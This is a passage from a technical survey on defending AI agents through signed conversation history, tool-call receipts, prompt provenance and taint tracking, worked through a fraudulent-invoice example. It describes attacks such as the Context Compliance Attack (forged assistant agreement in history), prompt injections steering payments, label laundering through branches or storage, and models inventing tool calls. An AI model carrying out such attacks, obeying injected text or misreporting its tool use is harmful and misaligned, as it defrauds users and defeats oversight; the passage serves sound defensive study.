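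Anthropic made the change mainly to prevent distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output without permission. A customer could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to print the reasoning that Anthropic had encrypted. The attacker is the carrier, a customer with a valid account and genuine blocks, so a signature that covered only the block would not stop them. The developer guide also gives a broader reason, which is that reasoning produced under one set of instructions shouldn't be usable under a hostile set.

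The rule that ties blocks to an account also helps protect any private information in the reasoning if a transcript leaks. The transcript includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning, but on the four models with this rule (Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), a stranger can't use an unlinked account to have the service read it.

The check also catches harmless edits. A program will invalidate all its earlier thinking blocks if it writes the current time into the system prompt on every request, or if it adds a temporary reminder and then deletes it. Anthropic recommends that developers change a conversation only by adding to the end, and provides special messages for changing instructions or tools partway through.

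The signature prevents Claude's reasoning from being moved to another conversation, but a customer can still edit the visible conversation by removing the thinking blocks first. The guide recommends removing them as a fallback when requests fail. Agents also commonly shorten long conversations by replacing everything so far with a summary, which leaves no thinking blocks to check.

### Invented conversation history

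Many model services are stateless, meaning they keep no record of a conversation between requests. The customer's program sends the whole history each time, including the messages the model supposedly wrote. The service has no copy to compare them with, so it can't verify that the model wrote them.

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes the Context Compliance Attack. An attacker adds a false exchange to the conversation history in which the model appears to have already agreed to help with a forbidden topic, then asks it to go ahead. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, tested 18 models on 11 forbidden tasks. They made five attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful on a task if any attempt worked. Only the two Llama 2 models resisted on every task.

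The models tested were from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how current ones would respond. The paper also reports no comparison with asking for the same content directly, so it's hard to know how much the false history contributed. Some of the tasks, such as a profane rant about inflation, might have worked without it. But the design problem doesn't depend on the success rate, because a stateless service can't recognise an invented message even if the model refuses the request.

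The invoice system has the same weakness if host A stores the reader agent's conversation between steps. Someone with access to this storage could insert a message in which the agent reports that the supplier's bank account matches the one on file. At the next step, the model would treat this message as its own earlier finding and might not check the account itself.

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies. The first is to keep the history on the server, so that the customer sends only new messages. This prevents a customer from inventing the model's messages, but the provider would have to store every conversation, which could be expensive. The second is for the provider to sign the history and reject any history that has changed. They suggest digital signatures, although HMAC would also work.

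The signature would have to cover the whole conversation up to that point. If the provider signed each message separately, an attacker could remove a refusal or insert a genuine answer from another conversation. Signing everything so far prevents both, but as with a chained log, an attacker could still cut off the newest messages, because a stateless service keeps no record of how long the conversation should be.

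Anthropic's conversation check comes close to this second remedy, since a thinking block's signature depends on all the messages before it. But someone who invents a conversation can leave out thinking blocks, and then there is no signature to check. Claude 4.6 and later models reject requests in which the customer has written the beginning of the model's next answer, but they still accept unsigned answers from earlier in the conversation.

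A provider could require a signature on every message from the model, but that would prevent developers from shortening a history or moving it from another company's model. It would be less disruptive to accept unsigned messages and treat them as text from the customer, with no more authority than anything else the customer writes.

Neither remedy works for models that users run on their own computers, because the user controls everything that enters the model and can skip any check around it. Russinovich and Salem suggest building signature checks into such models so that they reject any history with an invalid signature. A user who can modify the model might be able to remove those checks.

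Signing the history also doesn't prove that the user's messages and the tool results in it are genuine. The customer's program writes them, and the provider can only confirm that it received them. To show that a tool returned a particular result, the program that ran the tool has to sign that result.

### Receipts for tool calls

A model may report that it searched the supplier database when no search ever ran, or that it found three matches when there were none. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses HMAC to detect such claims in a system called NabaOS. The runtime, which is the ordinary code around the model, executes every tool call and writes a receipt for it. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier but never the key. The tag is

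tag = HMAC-SHA256(key, identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

The input hash is a SHA-256 hash of the call's parameters, and the output hash is a SHA-256 hash of the raw result. Anyone with the key can therefore confirm that a given tool received given parameters and returned a given result at the recorded time.

A receipt also contains the number of results, the duration of the call and a list of facts from the output, such as an email's sender and subject. The formula leaves these out, although Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature. The omission matters because the checker compares the model's claims with the count and the facts. Someone who could edit stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 and the tag would still verify. The runtime could prevent this by including the extra fields in the tag, or by recalculating them from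 the raw output, which the tag does cover.

NabaOS prompts the model to label each claim in its answer with a receipt identifier and a type, such as a direct report of tool output or an inference from it. The checker finds the receipt, verifies its tag and compares the claim with the recorded values. Models supplied these labels in about 85% to 92% of answers, and the checker treats answers without them as unsupported.

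Inside NabaOS, the tag contributes little to catching invented calls. Such a call fails because its identifier is missing from the runtime's list of receipts, and a list without any cryptography would reveal that too. The tag becomes useful when a receipt leaves the runtime, for example if host A sends one to host B with the payment request. It then matters more that the formula covers neither a session nor a recipient, because the relay could attach a genuine receipt for a different invoice. Host B would notice only if it also had the tool's output and compared the output's hash with the one in the receipt.

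Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 written scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Basu inserted a false claim into 1,200 of them, 200 for each of six types, and left the other 600 clean. NabaOS detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search found nothing, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It was weaker on inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and invented sources (78.4%). It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds to each answer.

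Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but six equally large groups with these rates would average about 87%. Basu also describes the detection of invented calls as deterministic, but doesn't explain why a lookup for a missing identifier would fail in nearly 6% of cases. The inserted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The test scenarios cite a call identifier that doesn't exist, but a real model might write "I checked the supplier database" without citing an identifier. The checker would then have to work out from the wording which call the model meant.

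Receipts are also unavailable when an outside agent runs its own tools. For such agents, NabaOS independently fetches the web pages they cite and repeats their calculations, which takes another 200 to 500 milliseconds.

A valid receipt shows only that a call ran and what it returned. If an attacker sends an invoice listing the attacker's bank account, and the agent accurately reports the number that the extraction tool read, the receipt will be valid and NabaOS would mark the claim "Fully Verified". In the benchmark, 98.7% of claims with this mark were correct, and most of the others were wrong because the tool's output was wrong. That rate depends on how often the test data contained bad tool results, so it doesn't apply to a mailbox where strangers deliberately send false information. Basu acknowledges that someone who controls a tool could use valid receipts to make misinformation look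 verified.

### Instructions derived from other instructions

When a user asks an agent to process the day's supplier invoices, the agent writes further instructions to itself and to tools, such as "extract the text of attachment 2" and "pay invoice 1207". A receipt can show that the payment tool ran, but not whether the payment instruction traces back to something the user requested. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) addresses this by signing each instruction, or prompt, together with links to its origins. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, whose commercial platform the design extends.

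Each authenticated prompt contains its text, an identifier, a link to its parent (the prompt it came from) and a policy. The agent signs all of these, and a checker in front of each tool verifies the signature with the agent's public key. A derived prompt also carries the text, identifier and signature of both its parent and the root (the user's original request). The parent shows the immediate reason for a step, and the root lets a checker compare the step with the original request.

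The policy lists allowed resources, denied resources and limits. When an agent derives a new prompt, it combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation. The combined policy allows only what all three allow, denies anything that any of them denies, and applies the strictest limit. If the user's request allows payments up to 5,000 and the payment tool allows only 1,000, the derived prompt has a limit of 1,000. As with the caveats in a macaroon, each step can narrow the permissions but never widen them. Rajagopalan and Rao prove this as a theorem and, as a consequence, that no later prompt can regain access to something the root denies.

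The theorem assumes that every agent combines the policies correctly. A compromised agent with its own key could sign a prompt with a more permissive policy than the parent prompt's, so the checker has to compare the two. The published checking procedure verifies the caller's signature and applies the tool's and organisation's policies, but does not make this comparison. The checker would also need more data than the prompt carries. Verifying the parent's signature requires the parent's policy, which is not among the listed fields. In a chain of five derived prompts, the last one also includes only the fourth and the root, not the three between them. A checker could fetch the missing parts from a log, if a trusted component keeps one.

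A second mechanism, authenticated context, protects the agent's accumulated state, such as earlier messages and tool results. After each call, the system computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ signature on the call ‖ result)

Each value depends on the one before it, so the values form a hash chain. If someone inserts the line "the user is an administrator" into the stored history, the recomputed values no longer match the recorded ones. The context also has an owner, which prevents one user's agent from writing to another's context, and a sequence number, which stops an attacker from reusing an old call.

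SHA-256 has no key, so an attacker who can rewrite both the history and the recorded values can recalculate the rest of the chain. The protection comes from the signatures that the caller and the tool produce for each step, and the checker must verify those signatures or keep its own copy of the latest value. The system can also record proof that a required step took place. A payment tool could refuse to run unless the context contains signed proof that the supplier check succeeded.

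### A harmful payment within the policy

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. The categories are injected commands, disguised commands, gradual drift from the user's request, false context, harmful combinations of tools, and replay. They call the list exhaustive but show only one representative attack for each category. They don't say how many attacks or legitimate requests they tested, and leave the full evaluation for a later appendix. Without those numbers, the result is better read as a demonstration that the checks work on chosen examples.

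The examples also favour the design, because requests for something the policy forbids are the easiest to stop. Several are attempts to reach passwords or credentials, and the policy explicitly denies any resource with "credential" in its name.

A fraudulent invoice for 480 is harder to stop. Suppose the user has asked the agent to process supplier invoices, and the policy allows payments up to 1,000. The agent reads the attacker's invoice and derives the prompt "pay 480 to this account". The agent's signature is valid, the parent and root are genuine, the amount is below the limit, and the sequence number is current. The hash chain is intact because the invoice text entered the context as the result of an authorised call. An optional language model scores how far each step has drifted from the root request, but this check also passes because the user asked the agent to pay invoices. The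 agent therefore pays the attacker.

The paper acknowledges that its methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions". The 100% figure can therefore apply only to attacks that break a signature, a sequence or a written policy. An outsider who sends a believable invoice doesn't need to break any of them.

A stricter policy could block this payment by requiring the account to match the supplier's record. But someone has to think of that rule in advance, and Rajagopalan and Rao name policy writing as their biggest limitation. A more general rule would require approval for any payment to an account number that came from an email. The design can't enforce this rule because it records which prompt led to which but doesn't track individual values. The hash chain contains both the invoice text and the payment call, but it doesn't show that the account number in the call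 came from the invoice.

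## Tracking taint inside one process

Taint tracking can supply the missing connection between the invoice's text and the account number in the payment call. The runtime (the program that runs the agent) stores a label beside each value and computes a new label whenever it computes a new value. In the simplest case, the company runs the extraction tool, the reader agent and the payment call in one process on host A, so no label has to leave that process.

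### How labels combine

The smallest useful set of labels has two elements, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), in the order T ⊑ U. The order gives the direction in which data may flow. A trusted value can go anywhere an untrusted one can, but not the other way round. When the runtime computes a result from several inputs, the result takes their join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that is at or above the label of every input:

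T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

One untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. Dorothy Denning described this approach in 1976 in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. The join, the operation that combines the inputs' labels, doesn't depend on their order, so rearranging a calculation doesn't change the result's label.

Labels can carry more detail than a single letter. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) uses a set of sources as the label, with a channel, a person and a device for each. The join is the union of the sets, so the label for a text based on a supplier's email and a colleague's message lists both.

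The same method can protect secrets. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a label that lists who may read a value. The join of two labels is their intersection. If the accounts and purchasing departments may read an invoice, and accounts and personnel may read a salary file, only accounts may read a text that draws on both. A system can track both trust and secrecy by giving each value a label for each.

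### The invoice from source to sink

A user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from Northgate Paper. The table traces a short program for this task. At first, `find_amount` and `find_account` are ordinary search functions with no model in them.

| Line | Code | Label of the result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `supplier = "Northgate Paper"` | T | The name comes from the user's request. |
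| 2 | `invoice = extract_invoice(supplier)` | U | The extraction tool is a source, so its output is untrusted even when its input is trusted. |
| 3 | `amount = find_amount(invoice)` | U | The only input is untrusted. |
| 4 | `account = find_account(invoice)` | U | The only input is untrusted. |
| 5 | `on_file = look_up_account(supplier)` | T | The company's own database and the supplier's name are both trusted. |
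| 6 | `memo = "Invoice from " + supplier` | T | T ⊔ T = T |
| 7 | `pay(supplier, amount, account, memo)` | No result yet | The arguments have the labels T, U, U and T. |

The payment call is the sink, so the runtime checks a policy before line 7 runs. A reasonable policy would require a trusted supplier and a trusted account, but accept an untrusted amount up to 1,000. The account is untrusted, so the runtime blocks the payment. The check does not depend on the invoice's wording, so it blocks both a crude injection and a plausible forgery with no hidden instruction.

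A genuine invoice fails too, because its account number also arrived by email. The programmer can solve this by passing `on_file` to the payment call instead of `account`. The money then goes to the account in the company's records, and an outsider controls only the amount, up to the limit. A named employee could also check the emailed account number and then promote it.

The policy works because each value has its own label. If the whole request shared one label, the untrusted amount would make everything untrusted, and the policy could no longer distinguish a safe account from a dangerous one.

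### Why these labels need no tag

An HMAC tag would add little inside one process. Host A tagged its messages because a relay could rewrite them, and no relay handles the values here. The outsider chooses the invoice's text, but the runtime keeps the label in a separate field that the text can't change. An attacker who could write to the process's memory could change the label, but they could probably also read an HMAC key from that memory or skip the check.

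The guarantee from taint tracking depends on the runtime's integrity and on complete rules for sources and propagation. Every operation that produces a value needs a rule, including text formatting, file access and calls to outside libraries. If a library returns an attacker's account number as a new string and the runtime labels new strings trusted (T) by default, the account number becomes trusted even though no one has compromised the runtime.

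Labels are easily lost when data passes through storage. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent could send a secret to its own user, read it back, and treat it as public. Costa and colleagues prevent this by making the label on a tool's result cover everything the tool reads from storage. Anything the tool writes to storage gets the same label.

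Zhong and colleagues treat unlabelled data as trusted and public, so a forgotten label removes the protection. Maloyan and Namiot's runtime instead blocks an action if it cannot list everything that contributed to it. Full coverage takes considerable work even for one agent program. Their design requires the runtime to intercept reads and writes at ten points, and the code they released implements five of them, around scheduled jobs.

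### What changes when a model writes the values

In ordinary code, you can see what a value depends on by reading the program. The memo on line 6, for example, depends only on the supplier's name. A language model's output may depend on any token in its context, including text that seems unrelated to the task, and nobody can tell which tokens by reading the model's weights. The safe rule is therefore to join the labels of everything in the context and attach the result to every output.

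Costa and colleagues describe a basic agent whose runtime keeps one label for the whole conversation and raises it as each new message arrives. Once the reader agent has seen the invoice, the runtime labels the conversation untrusted, along with every later tool call and its arguments, even the supplier's name that the user typed. Because of this over-tainting, also known as label creep, a policy that requires trusted payment calls would then refuse all of them.

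Maloyan and Namiot deliberately apply the safe rule. Their design treats everything that has entered the model's context since the session began as a cause of its next action, and a summary inherits the sources of the text it replaces. An attacker therefore can't remove a label by getting the model to paraphrase the text. To let useful work continue, the owner can grant a single-use approval for one exact action, including its arguments and target. But if owners have to approve nearly everything, they may stop reading the requests.

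CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS all try to keep the guarantee while tainting less.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. Its planning model writes the whole program before any untrusted text arrives. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The plan fixes which tools may run and how values pass between them.
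2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
3. When the plan needs a fact from free text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, the quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer as another labelled value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

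The program in the table could be a CaMeL plan, with the quarantined model doing the work of `find_amount` and `find_account`. If the invoice contains the line "already approved, pay twice", only the quarantined model reads it. That model can return a wrong value, but it can't add a second payment to a plan that already exists.

The quarantined model can still return the attacker's account number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not the data in them. Taint labels address this by marking which data is untrusted. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a plan fixes an email's subject and body in advance, and the quarantined model extracts the recipient's address from an untrusted message. The injected text can't change the subject or body, and the address still carries its untrusted label when it reaches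 the send call.

A formal analysis, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), gives a similar example for secrets. The quarantined model reads private notes and an outsider's email, then drafts a reply. Without labels, an injection in the email can make the model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. Labels prevent this because the draft is marked private if any of its inputs was private, and the interpreter refuses to send it.

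CaMeL still applies the safe rule to the quarantined model by giving each answer the combined label of all that model's inputs. But each call has only a few inputs, so the taint spreads no further than the answer. The same approach can work with several agents. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an injection in a database reaches two agents in turn, and each treats it as untrusted tool output that can't alter its plan.

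The drawback is that the planning model can't react to what the invoice contains. If the invoice refers to a credit note and the plan has no step for opening one, the agent won't open it. Some requests, such as "do the tasks in this email", let the untrusted text determine the sequence of actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* concludes that separating the models in this way does not solve such tasks.

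### FIDES: hide only what would raise the label

Costa and colleagues built FIDES around the ordinary agent loop, in which the model picks one tool call at a time. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each part's label with the conversation's label. If a part would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees the other parts as usual.

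For the invoice, the steps would be:

1. The model calls the extraction tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text and gives the model a name such as `invoice_0`.
2. The model asks an isolated second model to find the account number in `invoice_0`. FIDES stores the answer as `answer_0`, with the label U.
3. The model requests a payment to `answer_0`. It has still seen only trusted text, so the decision to make the call has the label T.
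4. FIDES replaces the variable name with its value and label, then checks the policy. The call is trusted but the account is not, so FIDES refuses the payment.

The basic tracker would have marked the call and all its arguments as untrusted. FIDES can distinguish a payment call made because the user asked for it from one made because of instructions in an invoice. A policy can then require a trusted call and a trusted account while accepting untrusted text in a harmless field such as the memo.

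If the model needs to read the invoice, it can open the variable. The conversation then takes the label U, and every later call inherits it.

FIDES also lets the planning model request an answer about a hidden text without opening it. The answer must be of a fixed type, such as yes or no, and the software that runs the isolated model prevents it from producing anything else. FIDES records the type in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, too little for a hidden instruction, so an operator may allow consequential actions to depend on it.

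A single yes-or-no answer can still do harm if the question is "Has someone approved this bill?" Several answers together can also convey a longer value. For example, 27 answers are enough to specify an eight-digit account number, because 2²⁷ (about 134 million) is more than the 100 million possible numbers. The join of many yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label, so it doesn't show how many answers contributed. An outsider can't choose the planning model's questions, which limits this risk, but an operator who accepts such answers should also limit their number.

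Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data that agents use for everyday tasks. FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when it had suitable policies, but practical attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, when the policy checks were off. The check at the sink stops the attack, while hiding text helps the agent keep working.

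### RTBAS: estimate which inputs mattered

RTBAS relies on the observation that a model's next step usually depends on a small part of the conversation. Before each step, the runtime does the following:

1. A screener selects the parts of the conversation that seem relevant to the next step.
2. The runtime joins the labels of those parts. The result is the label for the step.
3. The runtime blanks out every part of the conversation whose label is not at or below the step's label.
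4. The model reads what remains and writes its tool calls.
5. If the policy doesn't allow a call at that label, the runtime asks the user to confirm it.
6. The tool's result takes the join of its own label and the step's label.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that judges which parts of the input matter. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly an output depends on each part. They trained the network on 40 AgentDojo cases, and it was 81% accurate on test data.

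The screener's guesses are 81% accurate, which is too low to support a guarantee alone, but blanking makes most of the errors safe. If the screener wrongly leaves out the invoice, the model never sees it, so a trusted label on the next call is correct, though the task may fail for lack of information. If the screener wrongly includes the invoice, the user gets an unnecessary confirmation request.

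Zhong and colleagues conclude that screener mistakes cannot compromise security. That is convincing for text that the model reads, but an injection can still influence the screener's decision about whether the untrusted text stays visible. The blanking is also coarse because there are only two trust labels. Including one untrusted email sets the step's label to U, which makes all other untrusted text visible again.

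The published algorithm also appears to contain a mistake. It gives the model the full conversation when the model writes its final reply to the user, but the paper's definitions call for the blanked version. Implementing RTBAS from the definitions is safer, because the reply's label could otherwise be wrong.

RTBAS prevented every attack that violated a policy on AgentDojo, across 629 combinations of a user task and an attack. It mainly helps with steps that don't need untrusted text. Paying an invoice depends on the invoice, so RTBAS would ask the user to confirm each payment, much as a promotion would.

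### Influence without copying

The join rule follows values as the program copies and combines them. A value can also affect an action without appearing in it. Line 7 of the invoice program could become:

`if account == on_file: pay(supplier, amount, on_file, memo)`

The money can now go only to the account on file. But the untrusted account number still determines whether the payment happens, so an outsider could trigger or prevent it. This influence is an implicit flow, which Denning's 1976 model covers.

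A program can use branches to reproduce a value without copying it. For example, it could compare each digit of the untrusted account number with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and when one matches, append its own constant for that digit to a new string. The new string would equal the attacker's account number, but every character in it would come from the program's trusted text, so a tracker that follows only copying would label it T.

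The usual remedy is to give each branch the label of its condition. Everything computed inside the `if` would then be untrusted, including the decision to pay. A branch that doesn't run can also leak information. If `matched` starts as false and changes only when the accounts agree, leaving it false still reveals a mismatch, but a tracker that follows only the lines that run never updates the label on `matched`. Catching this requires analyzing both branches in advance. That is possible with a CaMeL plan, which exists before it runs, but much harder with an agent that picks each step as it goes.

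The designs differ in how much of this they cover. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers direct data flows but not what someone could infer from which tools the agent calls. They argue that a stricter rule would be impractical, because after reading anything secret an agent could not call any tool that might write public data. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives a stronger property for its own small programming language: changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that labels that track data flow but not control flow are insufficient for some plans.

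### What an agent can learn from a refusal

Even a refused call can leak information. In the private-notes example, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who sees refused calls and their arguments can learn about the notes. Revealing only the name of the refused tool was harmless in that example.

The agent also sees refusals. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, April 2026) describes an injection that makes an agent try to read a protected file. The runtime refuses, and the agent then follows the injection's instruction to email the attacker that the file exists. No protected data entered the conversation, so the email contains nothing that an ordinary secrecy label would track.

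Chinaei's system, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of tool calls, their results, individual fields in those results, and refused calls. A new call takes the lowest trust level among all the data it depends on, directly or indirectly. ARM also draws an edge from each refused call to the next call the agent makes, and blocks a call if such an edge leads to it. ARM can't detect whether the refusal influenced the model, so it uses the order of events instead.

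Chinaei acknowledges that this rule can block a harmless call that follows a refusal and can miss a leak that takes several steps. The published procedure also records each blocked call as a new refusal, so one refusal could cause a literal implementation to block every later call in the session.

The test used three scenarios that Chinaei wrote, one for each feature of the graph. ARM blocked all three attacks, while a simple baseline that only checks whether a value appeared earlier in the session blocked none. The ordinary join rule, with a label for each field, would already handle the attack in which an untrusted email passes through a formatting tool and the one that uses an untrusted address inside a contact record.

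The refusal scenario is new, but it is weaker than it looks because ARM refuses to read any file whose path is on a list, whether or not the file exists. The agent learns only that the path is protected. Systems that return different errors for missing and forbidden files do reveal whether a file exists, and returning the same error for both would remove that clue.

### Checking a finished run for influence

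The safe rule treats everything in the model's context as a possible influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which is meant to identify what actually influenced an action by examining the log after the agent has finished. It could therefore show that a fraudulent invoice led to a payment, but only after the money had been sent.

NeuroTaint first builds a graph of how data moved through tools and memory, and saves labels with stored records so that they persist between sessions. For each sensitive call, it then searches the arguments for traces of untrusted text. It checks for exact markers that it planted in the source, then for shared strings and similar meaning, first across the whole document and then in smaller pieces. If it finds nothing, it replaces the untrusted text with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent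 would still have made the call. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint treats that as evidence that the text influenced the call without being copied into it.

Cai and colleagues used TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, to compare NeuroTaint with a detector based on FIDES. In half the scenarios, untrusted data was meant to influence a sensitive call. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model and took the majority result.

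| Evidence needed to find the influence | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planted marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared text | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Similar meaning in a small part of a document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Change of behaviour without the source | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| All scenarios with influence | 200 | 187 | 108 |

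NeuroTaint also raised 16 false alarms in the 200 scenarios without influence, while the baseline raised 106. NeuroTaint's precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 92.1% and its recall (the share of real cases found) was 93.5%, compared with 50.5% and 54.0% for the baseline. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for the baseline.

These numbers are weak evidence of how well FIDES prevents attacks. FIDES checks whether untrusted data could have influenced a call, but TaintBench scores whether it actually did, so a cautious block can count as a false alarm. The baseline's misses are harder to explain, because a tracker that taints everything after an untrusted input should miss very few cases within a session. It flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests it didn't fit them properly.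 A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have had an F1 score of 0.667, well above the baseline's.

The two systems were almost equal on InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that scores unsafe actions, with F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.993 on its basic version. They tied on a filtered part of another benchmark, ToolEmu.

NeuroTaint uses semantic matching and a model's judgement to recover much of the influence that copying rules miss, including 37 of the 40 cases with no visible trace. It missed 13 cases of influence in all, mostly after repeated paraphrasing, and Cai and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who writes text to evade it. It is useful for investigating an incident or finding gaps in a policy, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether to allow a payment.

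### Origin labels inside the model

All these designs keep their labels outside the model. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) also gives the labels to the model. The application assigns each token one of four numbers, called ring IDs: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user's input and 3 for outside content.

The model receives this number in two ways. First, it adds a learned vector for the ring to each token's usual representation, with a learned scale that keeps the signal from fading. Second, it changes attention, the calculation that determines how much one token draws on another. The score for token i attending to token j becomes

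score = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / √d + b(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the tokens' internal representations, d is their dimension, rᵢ and rⱼ are their rings, and b is a learned number for each pair of rings. A negative b reduces attention. A value of −5, for example, would divide a token's weight by about 148 before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Training makes b strongly negative when the model's own tokens attend to outside content, and leaves it near zero for user input. Two rounds of fine-tuning teach the model what the rings mean and how to resist injected commands.

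Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on four datasets, and say the model also withstood attacks optimised with full access to its weights. They measured a reduction in successful attacks but didn't prove that outside text can't control the model. The bias weakens attention to the invoice but can't remove it, because the model has to read the invoice to do its job. Christodorescu and colleagues' warning about checks that work only most of the time therefore also applies here.

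The rings also record less than a taint label. They are meant to stop the model from following instructions in outside text while still letting it use that text as data, so a false account number can pass through without breaking any rule. Once the model writes that number into a summary, the summary's tokens belong to ring 1 because the model wrote them. The ring shows who wrote the text but not what it was derived from, so the runtime still has to track the account number and check its label before the payment call.

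## Carrying taint labels between processes and hosts

When the payment service runs on host B, outside the reader agent's process, the labels must be sent with the data. A tracker keeps each label beside its value in memory, so ordinary code that saves or sends the value does not include the label.

### How a label gets lost

Suppose the runtime on host A holds a payment request with three values: the supplier's name (T), the amount (U) and the account number (U). To send the request, host A has to serialise it, which means turning it into a string of bytes. In JSON, the result is

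`{"supplier": "Northgate Paper", "amount": 480, "account": "40217736"}`

Host B receives the account number without any record that it came from a stranger's email. The JSON library on host B builds three new values, which the tracker there must label. If new values are trusted by default, the attacker's account number passes the check before the payment call. If they are untrusted by default, the attack fails, but the supplier's name is also untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted supplier refuses every payment.

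A message queue loses labels in the same way, because it stores the bytes and delivers them to whichever program reads next. A database might keep the account number for a year and then return it as an ordinary string. A database can also compute new values from labeled ones, such as the sum of ten invoice amounts. The sum's label should be the join of the ten labels, but an ordinary database engine has no rule for combining labels.

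The remedy is for host A to write the label into the message:

`"account": {"value": "40217736", "label": "U", "source": "emailed invoice"}`

Code on host B must then restore the label before any other code uses the value. Each value still needs its own label, and both hosts must use the same label definitions. Without shared definitions, code on host B can't identify the source that host A records as "mailbox 3".

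A remote tool that keeps data between calls can lose a label even if every request and reply carries one, as in the earlier example of private messages that came back labelled public. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), CaMeL is exposed to this problem because it bases a reply's label on the tool's identity and the current call's arguments, and keeps no record of earlier calls.

A cautious client can label every reply as if it contained the most sensitive data the tool handles, but this can block more than necessary. In a test with a tool that followed the rules and handled data of mixed sensitivity, worst-case labels blocked all three attempts to post publicly, while labels based on each call blocked only one.

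### Three systems that send labels

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models could call tools. Three of their systems differ mainly in how much one machine has to trust another.

| System | What one machine sends | Whom the recipient must trust | Protection for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint-Exchange | The data, after a header that marks the tainted bytes | The tracker on the sending host and everything on the path | None described |
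| DStar | A message with a label and certificates | The sending host, but only for labels whose owners trust it | Authenticated traffic and signed certificates |
| Fabric | Labelled objects | The machines that each label's owner trusts | A secure connection, plus a signature on copies that pass through untrusted machines |

*Taint-Exchange* (Zavou, Portokalidis and Keromytis) extends a tracker that follows a program's machine instructions and keeps one taint bit for each byte of memory. When the program writes to a network connection, the tracker puts a header in front of the data that marks the tainted bytes, either with a bitmap (one bit per byte) or with a list of tainted stretches. A second copy of the tracker on the other side removes the header and marks the same bytes in the receiving program's memory, so neither program needs to be changed. The fixed part of the header takes 9 bytes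 and the bitmap for a 64-byte message takes another 8, so the message grows by 17 bytes.

The design does not authenticate the header, so anyone who can alter the traffic can set the taint bits to zero. A program that encrypts its own traffic doesn't protect the header, because Taint-Exchange adds it when the program hands the already encrypted data to the operating system. The two hosts would need an encrypted tunnel that carries both the header and the data.

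The tracker also clears the label on data that arrives through any system call it doesn't handle, which in effect treats that data as trusted. It doesn't track labels through memory that two programs share. It can mark a whole file as tainted but can't store labels for individual bytes.

Taint labels can also be lost when an agent calls a model, which often runs on a provider's machines without the tracker. Zavou and colleagues let an operator treat everything from a chosen connection as tainted. Doing this for the model's connection would be safe, but it would taint every reply.

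Most trackers that carry taint labels between hosts need special software on every machine. *Scalable and Cost-effective Data Flow Analysis for Distributed Software* (2023) describes one that requires a modified Java runtime and another that works only on a particular cloud platform. A company can install such software on its own hosts but not on a supplier's server.

**DStar.** In *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control*, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières present a design for machines that don't fully trust each other. A DStar label is a set of categories. An integrity category restricts who may have sent the data, and a secrecy category restricts who may receive it. A message with label L₁ can go to a process with label L₂ if two conditions hold:

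- L₁ contains every integrity category in L₂.
- L₂ contains every secrecy category in L₁.

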